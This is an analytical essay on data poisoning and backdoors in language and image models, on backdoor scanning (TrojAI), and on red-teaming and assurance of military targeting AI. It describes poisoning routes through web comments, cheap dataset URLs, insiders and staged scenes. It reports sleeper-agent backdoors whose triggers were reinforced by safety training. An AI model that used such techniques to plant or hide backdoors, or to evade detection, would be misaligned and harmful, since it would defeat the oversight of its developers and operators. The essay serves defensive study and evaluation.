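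An experiment from October 2026 shows how hard a backdoor can be to detect. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, trained language models of three sizes on web text, 0.1 per cent of which was poisoned. They then used only clean data to turn the models into agents that operate a computer by typing commands. For 92.7 per cent of requests containing the trigger, the largest agent issued the attacker's command at least once in 32 tries. Without the trigger, it almost never did. Before the clean training, the poisoned models of that size averaged 58.5 per cent on standard benchmarks, and an unpoisoned one averaged 58.3 per cent.

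The trigger in that result was an ordinary-looking folder name that came from the user's own request. A rare string of symbols worked for only 10.5 per cent of requests. Defenders who look for strange text may therefore miss an effective trigger.

### How little poison is enough

In October 2025, a team from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute found that the number of documents needed to poison a language model stays nearly constant as the model and its training data grow (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*). Researchers had previously assumed that an attacker must control a fixed share of the training data, which would make large models very hard to poison. The team trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training),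 and gave the larger models proportionally more text. Into each training set they mixed 100, 250 or 500 documents that linked a trigger phrase to gibberish.

The backdoor failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 in models of every size, which produced gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise. The 250 documents were 0.0035 per cent of the smallest model's training text and only 0.00016 per cent of the largest's. If success depended on the share of poisoned text, an attack that needed 250 documents against the smallest model would have needed about 5,400 against the largest. The team suggests that larger models learn more from each example, which may offset the extra clean text.

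A later paper, *SilentCall* (2026), supports the finding for fine-tuning, a different stage of training in which developers train an existing model further for a particular job. In 161 fine-tuning runs on a language model, whether a backdoor took hold depended on the number of poisoned examples, not their share of the data. Near the threshold number, the result depended on the run's random starting conditions.

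The backdoor in the 2025 study only made models produce gibberish, which is harmless compared with missing a launcher. Anthropic says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or more complex behaviour. All the models worked with text, so the study's figure of 250 is not an estimate for an image detector. The team also did not test whether the backdoor would survive the further training that developers give a model before release.

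Hu and colleagues have since shown that some backdoors survive it. Most of their results used about 100 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of poison, or 0.1 per cent of the training data, compared with about 420,000 tokens in the 250 documents. But even with about 500,000 tokens, or one part in 200,000, the largest model still sometimes issued the command. The attack worked better on larger models. At the 0.1 per cent share, it succeeded for 13 per cent of requests with the smallest model and 52 per cent with the middle one.

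### Public data, bought models and labels

Public data is the best-documented route by which poison could reach a military system. Many image datasets are lists of web addresses, and whoever controls an address can change what it shows. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026) cites a 2023 study that found an attacker could poison 0.01 per cent of the public dataset LAION-400M (about 40,000 of its roughly 400 million captioned pictures) for about $60.

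Attackers could also poison training data through web comments. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, simulated each step of this without posting anything. They found comment sections on 3.4 per cent of about 182,000 web pages. Of the comments they inserted into saved copies, 71.9 per cent survived conversion to plain text, and 5.5 per cent of those passed the filters that developers use to remove low-quality pages. Multiplying these rates gives 0.13 per cent, so an attacker who wanted 250 poisoned pages in a training set would have to try about 190,000 pages, which automated posting makes feasible. The study ruled out online advertisements as a route because their content does not appear in the text that developers collect.

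The general image model used as the starting point for a launcher detector may have learned from web pictures, and the language models in targeting systems learned from web text. BadNets showed that a backdoor in an image classifier can persist when developers retrain it for a new task.

A bought model could therefore bring in a backdoor that was not in the buyer's own data. Reese and colleagues describe how the security firm Wiz used weaknesses in the set-up of two commercial AI platforms, run by SAP and Hugging Face, to get into private models. An intruder with that access could have altered the models. These weaknesses are well documented, but the use of similar ones against a targeting system is conjecture.

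The people who label pictures could also mark some launchers as trucks. Souly and colleagues note that outside contractors often supply fine-tuning data and that an adversary might infiltrate them. They say researchers have studied this route less. In the closest public case, an intern at the Chinese company ByteDance allegedly sabotaged a model's training by altering code, according to a Reuters report cited by Reese and colleagues.

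A small military dataset may be easier for an insider to poison. MSTAR, a public set of radar pictures of military vehicles, has 233 training pictures of the BTR-70, a Soviet armoured troop carrier, so changing the labels on 23 would mislabel a tenth of them. *Noise-Aware and Dynamically Adaptive Federated Defense Framework for SAR Image Target Recognition* (2026) uses MSTAR to study a related danger, in which several organisations train a shared model, each on its own pictures, and some of them plant a backdoor in it. Allies might well train a shared detector this way to avoid handing over secret images.

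### Poisoning without a computer

An opponent who knows that satellites are overhead can poison the training data by choosing what to show them. The National Academies list camouflage, concealment and deception as ways to corrupt training data and labels. With these methods, the photographs are genuine, nobody breaks into a computer, and the analysts label what they see in good faith.

Suppose that for ten years a white command van accompanies every launcher that leaves its garrison, and that 950 of an attacker's 1,000 training pictures show the van. A detector that has learned to recognise the van instead of the launcher will find about 95 per cent of launchers in peacetime tests, but almost none in a war, when the crews leave the vans behind. The radar pictures with altered backgrounds give some idea of how large such an effect can be, because the program tested on them also relied on something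 other than the vehicle.

Missile tests offer a similar opportunity. Software that identifies a missile by its heat and flight path learns mostly from test launches, and the country that fires the missile decides how it flies. That country could test one type on unusual paths for years and save the normal paths for a war.

States certainly stage displays for foreign analysts, as North Korea probably did with its mock missiles in 2012, but the idea that a state has done so to mislead software is conjecture. It would also be difficult to do well, because crews would have to keep up the act for years without spoiling their own training, and the state staging the scenes could not check what the detector had learned. A simple deceptive habit is more plausible. For example, a unit might always park under the same kind of roof, then stop doing so when a crisis begins.

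Models also pick up false clues of this sort without an opponent's help. Reese and colleagues call them "natural trojans" and give the example of a model that associates cows with grass. A tester who finds that a detector depends on white vans may therefore be unable to tell whether an opponent planned it, but this hardly matters when deciding whether to use the detector.

### Records of origin and trusted pictures

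Developers can keep a record of where each picture came from and who has handled it. They can also store a hash, a short code computed from the file that almost certainly changes if anyone alters the picture. If the satellite operator computes the hash on receiving the image, a matching code years later is very strong evidence that nobody has changed the file since. Comparing hashes would also expose pictures that somebody swapped at a web address after the dataset's makers first recorded them. But these checks can't detect deception in the scene itself, such as a plywood missile.

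A trusted reference set is a collection of pictures whose contents the testers have confirmed independently, perhaps from inspections or a human source. A small set can reveal large faults. If the poisoned radar program were right 99.86 per cent of the time, it would probably make no errors on 100 clean pictures, but at its true rate of 82.18 per cent it would make about 18. Finding small faults takes many more pictures, since measuring a rate near 95 per cent to within one point takes about 1,800. A trusted set cannot reveal a backdoor unless one of its pictures contains the trigger.

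Developers who suspect poisoning could go back to the last dataset they trusted and retrain. *AI-NC3 Integration in an Adversarial Context* (Wehsener, Reddie and colleagues, 2023) describes a nuclear crisis exercise in which players proposed this but also asked whether it was technically feasible. The developers would need to know when the poisoning began, and they would have to discard all the data collected since. If an opponent had been staging scenes for ten years, the last trustworthy pictures might show launchers that were no longer in service.

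Training a poisoned model further on clean data does not reliably disable a backdoor. It worked in one set-up in *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026), where researchers had planted the backdoor during fine-tuning. But when Hu and colleagues used the same type of clean training, their attack's success rate fell only from 92.0 to 91.3 per cent. Reese and colleagues describe the 2024 "Sleeper Agents" experiments, in which training meant to remove bad behaviour sometimes taught models to recognise their triggers better. A developer who does not know the trigger has no direct way to check whether the retraining worked.

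### What TrojAI found

The fullest public evidence on detecting backdoors in finished models comes from TrojAI, a programme that began in 2020 under IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community. Its test teams built 19,264 models, about half of them with backdoors. Research groups practised on some of these and then submitted scanning programs, which the test teams ran on models the groups had never seen.

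Weight analysis and trigger inversion did best. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in a model's parameters. It is fast but becomes less effective on large models. Trigger inversion searches for a small change to the input that consistently produces the same wrong answer. For example, if a single patch makes a detector miss almost any vehicle, the model probably has a backdoor. Trigger inversion needs much more computing, but Reese and colleagues judge it arguably the more successful of the two.

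They score each scanner by the chance that it rates a randomly chosen backdoored model as more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The best results for trigger inversion in five of the rounds were as follows:

| Type of model | Round | Models in the test set | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image classification | February 2021 | 288 | 0.93 |
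| Image classification | September 2022 | 216 | 0.86 |
| Object detection | February 2023 | 185 | 0.93 |
| Detecting malicious network traffic | February 2024 | 48 | 0.71 |
| Language models | April 2024 | 12 | 1.00 |

The perfect score for language models is less impressive than it looks, because the test set had only 12 models, and their backdoors linked fixed phrases to fixed replies, which made them easy to find. Reese and colleagues call large language models a "security crisis" because the number of possible inputs makes the usual scanning methods impractical.

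Scanners also did poorly under conditions their makers had not tuned them for. One team's entries did well on models from the third image-classification round but badly on models from the second and fourth. Some teams' later entries generalised better. A military buyer would be scanning for a backdoor designed by an opponent who had probably read the programme's publications. One of the programme's research groups designed a backdoor that evaded a common form of trigger inversion.

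The value of a clean scan depends on how likely a backdoor was beforehand. A scanner with a score of 0.96 could flag roughly 90 per cent of backdoored models and 10 per cent of clean ones. If one model in 100 has a backdoor, then among 1,000 models this scanner would flag nine of the ten backdoored ones and 99 clean ones. Only one alarm in 12 would be real, but a model that passed would have only about a 0.1 per cent chance of a backdoor, down from 1 per cent, which is useful reassurance for most purposes.

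A system for disarming a nuclear power would be a far more attractive target. If the chance of a backdoor were 50 per cent before the scan, it would still be 10 per cent after a clean result. If a backdoor would ruin the strike, the chance of success would then be at most 90 per cent. The testers have no good way to choose between 1 and 50 per cent as the starting figure, because the chance of a backdoor depends on an opponent's secret efforts.

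Developers also cannot simply remove a backdoor once they find it. Reese and colleagues call complete removal an unsolved problem. In one test on image classifiers, the best method they compare cut the backdoors' success rate to 7 per cent, while the models still classified 96 per cent of clean pictures correctly. That might make an expensive model usable for ordinary work, but at that rate, if 100 launchers carried the trigger, the repaired model would still miss about seven. The method also needed 300 reference pictures, and in another test it worked less well when those came from a different setting.

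### A vote among 101 models

A different approach lets developers prove that a limited amount of poison makes no difference, without having to find it. They use a fixed rule to assign each training picture to exactly one of 101 slices, and train a model on each slice. The models then vote on every new picture.

An attacker who adds or removes one training picture changes one slice and therefore at most one model. Suppose 80 models vote "launcher" and 21 vote "truck", a gap of 59. In the worst case, each poisoned picture turns one "launcher" vote into a "truck" vote and narrows the gap by two. After 29 poisoned pictures the vote is 51 to 50, and the answer is still "launcher". A thirtieth could reverse it. In general, the answer cannot change unless the number of poisoned pictures exceeds half the gap, rounded down.

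The proof holds for any trigger and any method of poisoning, including ones that nobody has invented yet, but only if the 101 models share nothing that an attacker could have altered. If they all start from the same bought model, for example, a backdoor in that model could reach every one of them. Replacing a picture counts as two changes if the rule assigns the new picture to a different slice, because both slices are then affected. The proof also covers only the answer to one particular picture. It shows that limited poisoning could not have changed that answer, but the answer may still be wrong.

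The protection is also modest, since even a unanimous vote of 101 models is safe against only 50 poisoned pictures. To withstand 250, the developers would need at least 501 models that all agreed. Each extra slice of the training data leaves every model with less to learn from, which is a serious problem when the targets are rare. If an agency divides 60 pictures of launchers among 101 models, at least 41 models will train without any.

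The guarantee does not protect against staged behaviour. Suppose the developers have 1,010 pictures of launchers, ten in each slice, and about 909 of them show the white van. All 101 models learn to look for the van. When a launcher drives past without one, they vote 101 to 0 for "truck". Changing any 50 training pictures could not have altered that answer, so the method gives it the highest possible assurance. The method relies on a majority of good pictures to outvote a minority of bad ones, but the opponent staged what most of these pictures show.

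More pictures of the same launchers will not fix this, so the developers need evidence not staged by the opponent. They could edit the van out of some photographs and see whether the detector still finds the launcher. They could also rely more on features that are hard to fake, such as the tracks a 100-ton vehicle leaves in soft ground. Both remedies require someone to suspect the van, or at least to ask what else appears in nearly every picture.

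### Whether fear of poisoning is enough

Fear of data poisoning may be enough to make leaders distrust an AI system, even if no opponent has poisoned its data. In the exercise run by Wehsener and colleagues, players acted as national security advisers in a crisis among four fictional countries. They feared data poisoning and repeatedly asked how they could be sure it had not happened, especially when a decision rested on one system that combined many streams of data. They also had more confidence in human sources than in machines, though the exercise did not measure how much more.

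This is some evidence that the mere possibility of poisoning discourages reliance, but the players were still willing to keep the systems running during a crisis to learn how accurate they were. AI researchers took part and raised many of the technical questions, and officials playing without them might have worried less. Use of Maven grew rapidly in 2026 even though the danger of poisoning was well known, presumably because commanders found the system useful and could recover from many of its mistakes.

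Doubt about the data mostly favours caution in a disarming strike, since a president who thinks the list of launchers may be corrupt has another reason not to attack. In early warning, doubt can make an attack more likely. A leader who suspects that somebody has trained the software to ignore real missiles will not be reassured when it reports nothing, and may act on weaker evidence from elsewhere. Wehsener and colleagues say that Russia's military worries about poisoned data and about failing to notice a real attack.

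### The case for poisoning an opponent's systems

In the Lieber Institute's *Data Poisoning as a Covert Weapon* (2025), Major Aaron Conti, a US Army lawyer, argues that the United States should covertly corrupt the data behind its adversaries' military AI. Like other covert action, this would need a presidential finding and notice to Congress. Conti argues that poisoning costs little, is hard to trace and could make enemy drones misidentify American vehicles. The system performs worse if the poisoning goes undetected, and if the adversary discovers it, the loss of trust may lead commanders to return to slower human methods.

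Conti accepts serious risks. Adversaries could do the same to the United States, which is particularly exposed because it uses so much open and commercial data. An adversary might also keep using a corrupted system and blame the United States if it kills civilians. Conti would limit the effects to clearly defined military situations, but that requires the attacker to predict how someone else's secret system will behave.

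The attacker would also struggle to know whether the poison had worked. In the *SilentCall* experiments, whether a backdoor took hold near the threshold depended on chance, and the researchers could inspect their own models. An intelligence service probably couldn't inspect the adversary's system, and the adversary might retrain it the following month. Anthropic considers poisoning "somewhat defense-favored" because the attacker must choose the poisoned samples first, and the defender can then inspect both the data and the model. That advantage is smaller when the defender cannot tell a staged scene from a real one.

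Suppose a country has poisoned the system that a rival would use to find the country's nuclear launchers. If it keeps this secret, the rival still trusts the system and may attack. The launchers would survive, but the war would have started. If the country reveals the poisoning to deter an attack, the rival can look for the fault and repair it. The country could announce only that the system may be corrupt, without giving details, but any country can say that, whether or not it has poisoned anything.

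## What red-teaming can and cannot show

Testers can check a system against the disguises and poisoned data they have thought of. To look for weaknesses they have missed, a military can appoint a red team, a group that attacks the system as an adversary would. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) states that comprehensive testing is no longer feasible for many AI components, partly because small changes in the input can change the output. A red team searches for the few inputs that an opponent would want to use, rather than trying to cover every input.

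### A red-team exercise, step by step

A red team attacking a system that finds missile launchers would first agree with the people who ordered the exercise on which parts of the system it may attack and what counts as a success. A success might be a launcher missing from the final target list, a false target on the list, or a list that arrives too late to use.

Red-teaming should cover much more than the image-recognition model. *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)*, Bastian's (2025) slides for a DARPA programme he manages, marks eight places where an attacker could interfere with a battlefield AI system. They include the landscape in front of the sensors, the sensors themselves, the database of training pictures, and the feed that delivers new pictures to the model. A red team that attacked only the model would not have found the outdated record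 behind the strike on the school at Minab.

The organisers then decide how much the imaginary attacker knows. DARPA's *Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD)* (2019) distinguishes white-box attacks, in which the attacker has the full details of the model, from black-box attacks, in which the attacker can only submit inputs and see the answers. In a blind attack, the attacker has no details of the model and cannot submit inputs. The National Academies think attacks that need free access to a model are unlikely to be practical against a well-protected system, though an attack developed on a substitute model may still succeed. Repeating the exercise at each level of knowledge shows how much of the protection comes from secrecy. If the team can hide 80 of 100 launchers with full knowledge but only 15 with none (invented figures), the system's protection depends mainly on keeping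 the model secret.

The organisers can give the red team access to the data and the model, or make it break in. DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2025), which invites companies to join the programme, offers the team no passwords, no copy of the model and no backdoors installed in advance. This is realistic, but a team that spends its whole week failing to get past the passwords learns nothing about what an insider could do. A sensible compromise is to let the team try to break in for a few days and then give it access anyway. The team can then plant a backdoor and check whether the system's monitoring software detects the errors it causes, as the National Academies suggest.

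If an attack works on a computer, the red team then has to test it outdoors on real trucks. The analysts should work as usual, without knowing which days the trials fall on, because people look more carefully when they expect a trick.

For each successful attack, the team reports how to repeat it, how often it worked, what the team had to know, and how much time and money it took. The developers then repair the fault, perhaps by retraining the model. The team repeats the attack and tries variations on it, because a detector trained to ignore one printed pattern may still fail on another.

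Testers must also rerun the ordinary tests after a repair, because making a system harder to attack can make it worse at its normal task. According to the National Academies, performance often falls as resistance to attack improves. *ARMOR* (2026) presents a training method for making aerial detectors harder to fool and tests it with printed patches on car roofs. In blurred pictures, an attack patch cut an ordinary detector's average confidence score from 0.92 to 0.11, while the ARMOR detector still scored 0.59. A buyer who saw only the results under attack would miss that, without an attack, the ARMOR detector scored only 0.65 on blurred pictures, compared with 0.92 for the ordinary detector.

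### Why a failed attack proves so little

If the red team can repeatedly hide a truck from the system, the system has a fault, however well it did in other tests. A failed attack is much weaker evidence, because it shows only that this team, with the skills, tools and time it had, did not find a fault.

Suppose a team has a 10 per cent chance each week of finding a particular fault. In a one-week exercise, the team will miss it nine times in ten, but an equally skilled opponent who works on the problem for a year has a 99.6 per cent chance of finding it. The opponent may also be more skilled, and can stop after finding one fault it can exploit.

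A red team that reports no faults may have missed them. The organisers can check how well the team finds faults by secretly planting, say, ten in the system beforehand. If the team finds only two of them, it has probably missed most of the real ones too. This works only if the planted faults are about as hard to find as the real ones, which the organisers have to guess.

### Estimating the faults that nobody found

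With two independent teams, the organisers can estimate how many faults remain. Suppose the first team finds 20 faults and the second finds 15, of which ten are the same. The first team found ten of the second team's 15 faults, or two-thirds. If it found the same share of all the faults in the system, its 20 are two-thirds of the total, so there are about 30:

total ≈ 20 × 15 ÷ 10 = 30

Together the teams found 25 different faults (20 + 15 − 10), which leaves about five undiscovered. Biologists use the same method to estimate the number of fish in a lake. They mark some fish, release them and check how many of the next catch carry marks.

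The estimate is rough when the numbers are small. If the teams had found only eight faults in common, the estimate would be about ten unfound faults, and with 12 in common it would be two. The teams also have to agree on what counts as the same fault. One may report "misses launchers under wet netting" and the other "misses launchers in rain", and the organisers must work out whether these have one cause or two.

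A more serious problem is that both teams tend to find the easy faults. Suppose the system has 120 faults, of which 20 are easy to find and 100 are hard. The first team finds 15 easy faults and five hard ones, and the second finds 13 easy and two hard. If each team finds faults at random within each group, they will have about ten in common, nearly all of them easy. The counts are then the same as in the first example, so the formula again estimates 30 faults in total, which implies that five remain undiscovered when there are actually 95.

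Teams that think alike make this worse, because they find more of the same faults than chance would predict, and a large overlap lowers the formula's estimate of how many faults remain. There may also be faults that neither team can find. If the opponent has a secret type of netting that defeats the sensor, and neither team has ever seen it, neither will list that fault. The estimate would be the same however many such secrets the opponent had.

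The formula can also overestimate the number of faults. If one team consists of hackers and the other of camouflage experts, they may find only one fault in common, and the formula would then give a total of 300. Organisers who want the estimate need two teams with the same task and broad skills. If they mainly want to find faults, teams that differ as much as possible are the better choice, but the estimate will be poor.

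### What GARD tested

GARD, short for Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception, was a four-year DARPA programme to develop defences against attacks that fool AI by manipulating its inputs. It was due to start in December 2019 and wind down in fiscal 2024. DARPA planned at least one physical trial in each of the programme's three phases, and the other trials were to use digital images or simulation. The evaluations used only attacks that researchers had already published, and attacks on military systems were out of scope.

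The main score was the share of lost accuracy that a defence recovered. If a program gets 90 per cent of pictures right normally, 10 per cent under attack, and 66 per cent under attack with the defence, the defence has recovered 56 of the 80 points lost and scores 0.7. DARPA's goals for still images rose from 0.3 in the first phase to 0.95 in the last. DARPA also warned that a simpler measure, the gap between normal accuracy and accuracy under attack with the defence, could be gamed. If a weak attack lowers accuracy only from 90 to 85 per cent, a useless defence will show a gap of just five points.

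The programme's public results are mostly tools. DARPA's *GARD* lists a virtual testbed called Armory, a library of attacks and defences called the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, a set of pictures for studying physical patches, and some deliberately broken defences for testers to practise on. It lists no scores against the 0.95 goal. DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery* (2024) reports that a DARPA official said GARD had built "state-of-the-art defenses" and had given some of the tools to the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO). *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (2024) notes that the set-up for GARD's seventh evaluation added patches to the pictures digitally rather than physically.

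Midway through its work, DARPA (2021) reported that developers often believed a defence would work against a wide range of attacks, then found that it failed after even minor changes. This may be the most useful finding for a buyer. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) also showed that defences that pass fixed tests often fail against attackers who adapt to them, and *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) describes the same risk for language models.

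### SABER and the medical chatbots

SABER is closer to a real red-team exercise. A government team, using tools from several companies, will attack existing military systems in the field. It will first try to slow down a self-driving ground vehicle, then to make drones fail on reconnaissance and strike missions. The team will test each system in four week-long trials over nine months, and can improve its methods between trials.

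DARPA will score the team on the system's performance under attack (as a share of its normal performance) and the time and cost of the attack, each on a scale from zero to one. The score is one divided by the weighted average of the three, so it rises as attacks become more damaging, faster or cheaper. Suppose the three have equal weights and, in the first month, the vehicle keeps 80 per cent of its speed under attack, with time at 0.7 and cost at 0.6. The average is 0.7 and the score is about 1.43. If all three fall to 0.5 by the ninth month, the score rises to 2, which meets DARPA's target of a 40 per cent improvement.

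The vehicle in this invented example has not changed. A report from the first month would have shown that it kept most of its speed under attack, and the later result would differ only because the team was better prepared. In slides, Bastian proposes the inverse of the score as a proxy for security risk. By the formula, this inverse falls as the attacks improve, so readers would have to remember that a low figure means high risk.

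SABER has not yet published any results. Kitware (2026), one of the companies involved, announced its two-year, $4 million contract only in May. DARPA's *SABER* states that researchers have not yet demonstrated attacks of this kind in operational settings, and that the risks to battlefield AI remain "largely unknown". The risks might be smaller than laboratory studies suggest, since those studies usually give attackers far more control than they would have on a battlefield. The programme excludes language models, so it will not test the agents that now help to prepare American target lists.

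The CDAO's best-known red-teaming exercise tested AI for medical use rather than targeting. In autumn 2024, more than 200 clinicians and healthcare analysts tested how well three language models gave medical advice and summarised patients' notes. They reported over 800 possible vulnerabilities and biases, according to the Military Health System's *2024 Lays the Foundation for Using Artificial Intelligence in Military Medicine* (2025). The exercise shows how quickly a large and varied group can find problems. To estimate what the group missed, the organisers would also need to know how often different people reported the same fault. The participants were well placed to spot a dangerous summary, but probably not to attack the models as a foreign intelligence service would.

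### Who should do the attacking

The developer's own staff should attack the system first, because they know it best and can repair a fault the day they find it. But they share the assumptions that went into the design, and their employer wants to sell the system. The military unit that will use it knows things the developer does not, such as which warnings tired analysts ignore, but may have nobody who can design an attack on a model.

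A team that answers to neither should therefore run the last exercise before a decision. DARPA applied this rule in GARD by barring any organisation that developed defences from also running the evaluation. The Federation of American Scientists' *Moving Beyond Pilot Programs to Codify and Expand Continuous AI Benchmarking* likewise urges the Pentagon to move beyond vendor-led tests. Such teams are still hard to set up. Bastian noted in slides from March 2025 that no part of the department had proper guidelines for certifying and using AI red teams.

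Testers who work for a different employer may still share the developers' ideas. GARD's manager, Bruce Draper, told the Open Source Initiative's *How to secure AI systems* that the programme had made one set of tools for developers and another for testers. But the testers' set takes many of its attacks from the developers' library. If a developer and an independent tester both begin with those tools, they will find many of the same faults, and the two-team formula will give a reassuring result even if both have missed others.

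### The effect of secrecy

Draper wanted GARD's tools to be public because cryptographers had improved their codes by letting anyone try to break them. SABER, however, is mostly secret. According to DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025), people need a security clearance to take part in the field trials, and DARPA must approve anything they publish.

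Militaries have good reason to keep red-team results secret. An opponent could use a public list of a targeting system's faults to defeat it, and secrecy also keeps opponents from practising on the system. But secrecy means fewer people can look for faults, and it makes it harder for outsiders to notice that an exercise was too easy. SABER also excludes any technique classified above "secret", so its team cannot use the most closely guarded American methods, even though an opponent will use its own best methods. A military could publish its general testing methods and keep the faults secret, though it would still need outsiders with security clearance to check the results.

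### Raising the opponent's costs

Supporters of red-teaming can reply that it is useful even if it misses some faults. Suppose a system has 30 faults, and an opponent has a 10 per cent chance of finding and using each one. The chance that at least one will work is about 96 per cent. If two teams find 25 of the faults and the developers repair them all, that chance falls to about 41 per cent. The opponent must also work harder, because the easiest attacks no longer work. In *ARMOR*, a printed roof patch cut an ordinary detector's confidence from 0.83 to 0.01 in clear pictures, but the improved detector's confidence was still 0.75.

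Draper hopes that developers will share new defences as fast as attackers find ways round the old ones, and does not expect anyone to invent a defence that is "perfect forever". This argument is strong when applied to systems in daily use.

The argument is much weaker when applied to a disarming strike. A 41 per cent chance of a working attack is still intolerable if a single such attack can hide enough launchers to retaliate, and in the example with 95 faults remaining, the opponent would be almost certain to find one. Repairs that raise the price of an attack from $1 million to $20 million may deter a militia, but a state could easily pay that to protect its nuclear arsenal.

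### What the red team should write down

A good red-team report lists the attacks the team tried, the attacks it did not try, and the effort it spent. An invented example might read: "Eight people attacked this version of the system for 12 weeks, with full access to the model for the last six. They tried 31 attacks, and nine worked. They did not try bribing an analyst or breaking into the satellite operator's network."

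The effort spent on each attack matters most for the 22 that failed. An attack the team gave up on after an afternoon might work for an opponent who spends a month on it, but if three specialists spent the whole 12 weeks on an attack, its failure is some evidence that the system can resist it. The report should also say why the team left any attacks out, because a rich country may be able to afford an attack that the team ruled out as too expensive rather than impossible.

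*ARMOR* shows how useful such a note can be. It tests patches on the car's roof and on the ground around the car. Designing ground patches to defeat the new detector would have cost over 600 times as much as designing roof patches, so the researchers used existing ground patches, which had little effect. They add that ground patches are realistic only for stationary cars. Missile launchers in their garrisons are also stationary, and a state that wanted to hide them could probably afford the attack that the researchers could not.

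## Deciding on use when the evidence is incomplete

Whoever decides whether to use a targeting system will have test scores, simulation results and a red-team report, all with gaps. An assurance case links each claim about the system to the evidence for it, so the decision-maker can allow the uses that the evidence supports and refuse the rest.

### A worked assurance case

This example uses a hypothetical system with two parts, and all the figures for it are invented. A detector marks possible mobile launchers in satellite images. An AI agent built on a language model then searches other intelligence about each marked vehicle and writes a short report for an analyst.

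Testers gave the detector 200 secret pictures, each of a different launcher in dry weather, and it marked 190 of the launchers. A detector that found fewer than 90 per cent of launchers would do this well less than 5 per cent of the time, so the testers can claim with 95 per cent confidence that it finds at least 90 per cent in these conditions. The detector marked 24 of 40 launchers in snow, and 36 of 60 under kinds of netting that the developers had kept out of its training.

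The agent needs different tests. In ordinary testing, testers must know the range of a system's behaviour well enough for a sample to represent the whole, though they need not list everything it might do. In their review of 240 testing practices, Richard and colleagues identified eight assumptions of this kind, in four groups. Testers assume that they can specify what the system will receive and do, that it stays the same after the test, that results for its parts hold for the whole, and that people can supervise it. All eight assumptions are less likely to hold for agents. The agent in the example chooses which files to search, so nobody can specify its inputs in advance.

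The testers gave the agent 50 marked pictures, 20 times each, to see how much its answers varied. In 30 of the 1,000 runs, its conclusion differed from its usual one for that picture. Reviewers also checked every step behind 150 of its reports, because an agent can reach a right answer through faulty steps. The conclusion was right in 138, but 12 of those relied on an old picture or on records of the wrong vehicle, which leaves 126 reports that were right for good reasons. Engineers also proved that the code lets the agent read the target database but not write to it.

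| Claim | Evidence | What would void it | Expiry |
|---|---|---|---|
| In dry weather, with these satellites, the detector marks at least 90% of the launchers an analyst would recognise | 190 of 200 secret pictures | A new sensor, new software, or a change in how crews hide | 31 October, before the first snow |
| At least three-quarters of the agent's reports are right and follow from sound steps | 126 of 150 reports | A model update or a new data source | One month |
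| Repeating a request changes the agent's conclusion about 3% of the time | 1,000 runs on 50 pictures | A model update or a change in the agent's memory | One month |
| The agent cannot write to the target database | A proof about the code | Any change to the code or to the database's connections | Next software release |

Each row also needs an argument that the result will hold in use. For the detector, the argument is that the test pictures came from the same satellites, the same country and the past year. The third row has a weaker argument, because 1,000 runs on 50 pictures are little evidence of what would happen with a picture unlike those 50. The proof also has a gap, because an analyst could still copy the agent's report into the database by hand.

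The last two columns follow a proposal by Richard and colleagues for handling doubts that testing cannot remove. They recommend setting conditions under which the evidence expires and naming someone responsible for the remaining uncertainty, which makes the decision to field a system "a continuing act". In the example, the officer who owns the first claim would have to switch the detector off in November or collect enough snow pictures to support a new claim. Without that deadline, analysts would probably keep using the detector through the winter, because nothing on the screen would look different.

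Four successful claims do not show that the whole system works. If the detector and the agent erred independently, about 80 launchers in 100 would get a mark and a sound report (0.95 × 0.84). But their errors might not be independent, because the agent could treat the detector's mark as evidence in itself, or find one of its own old reports in the files and count it as a second source. Only testing the two parts together would show how often this happens.

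The system missed ten of the 200 launchers that analysts had already found, so the testers cannot claim that it finds every launcher. They also cannot claim to know how well it would work in a crisis, when crews would leave their garrisons and might use the unfamiliar netting. They cannot rule out a backdoor in the detector, because their pictures may not have contained the trigger. They have not shown that analysts will catch the system's mistakes, because they tested no analysts.

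### Five ways to act under doubt

The safest response to these gaps is to restrict the system to uses that people can reverse. If a mark only sends a drone for a closer look, a false alarm wastes a flight. A commander should send the drone when the probability *p* that the mark is right satisfies

*p* × gain > (1 − *p*) × loss

If a confirmed sighting is worth $40,000 and a wasted flight costs $2,000, the drone should fly whenever *p* exceeds about 5 per cent, so even a mediocre detector is useful. Every flight also adds to the test evidence by showing whether the mark was right. A disarming strike has neither advantage. The loss on the right-hand side is a nuclear war, and nobody can undo the strike once the warheads have landed.

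Commanders can also require independent confirmation, by a radar picture or a human source, before anyone acts on a mark. A second report is independent only if it could differ from the first when the first is wrong. Two screens that draw on the same outdated database, as in the Minab strike, count as one source. Confirming targets before a strike is possible in principle but takes time. With ten drones and half an hour for each launcher, confirming 100 launchers takes five hours, and many of those confirmed first could have moved by the end. Confirmation also checks only the launchers on the list, so it cannot reveal any that are missing.

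Another option is to have the system abstain when its confidence is low. Suppose a program classifies 1,000 pictures and gets 100 wrong. If it abstains on the 150 with the lowest confidence, and those include 70 of the errors, it makes 30 errors in the remaining 850, or 3.5 per cent. Analysts then judge the 150 themselves. This depends on the program having low confidence on the pictures it would get wrong, and the US Air Force's experimental program that was "confidently wrong" would have abstained on very little. In a disarming strike, abstaining on individual launchers is useless because any launcher the program does not classify may fire back, but the attacker can still decide not to strike at all.

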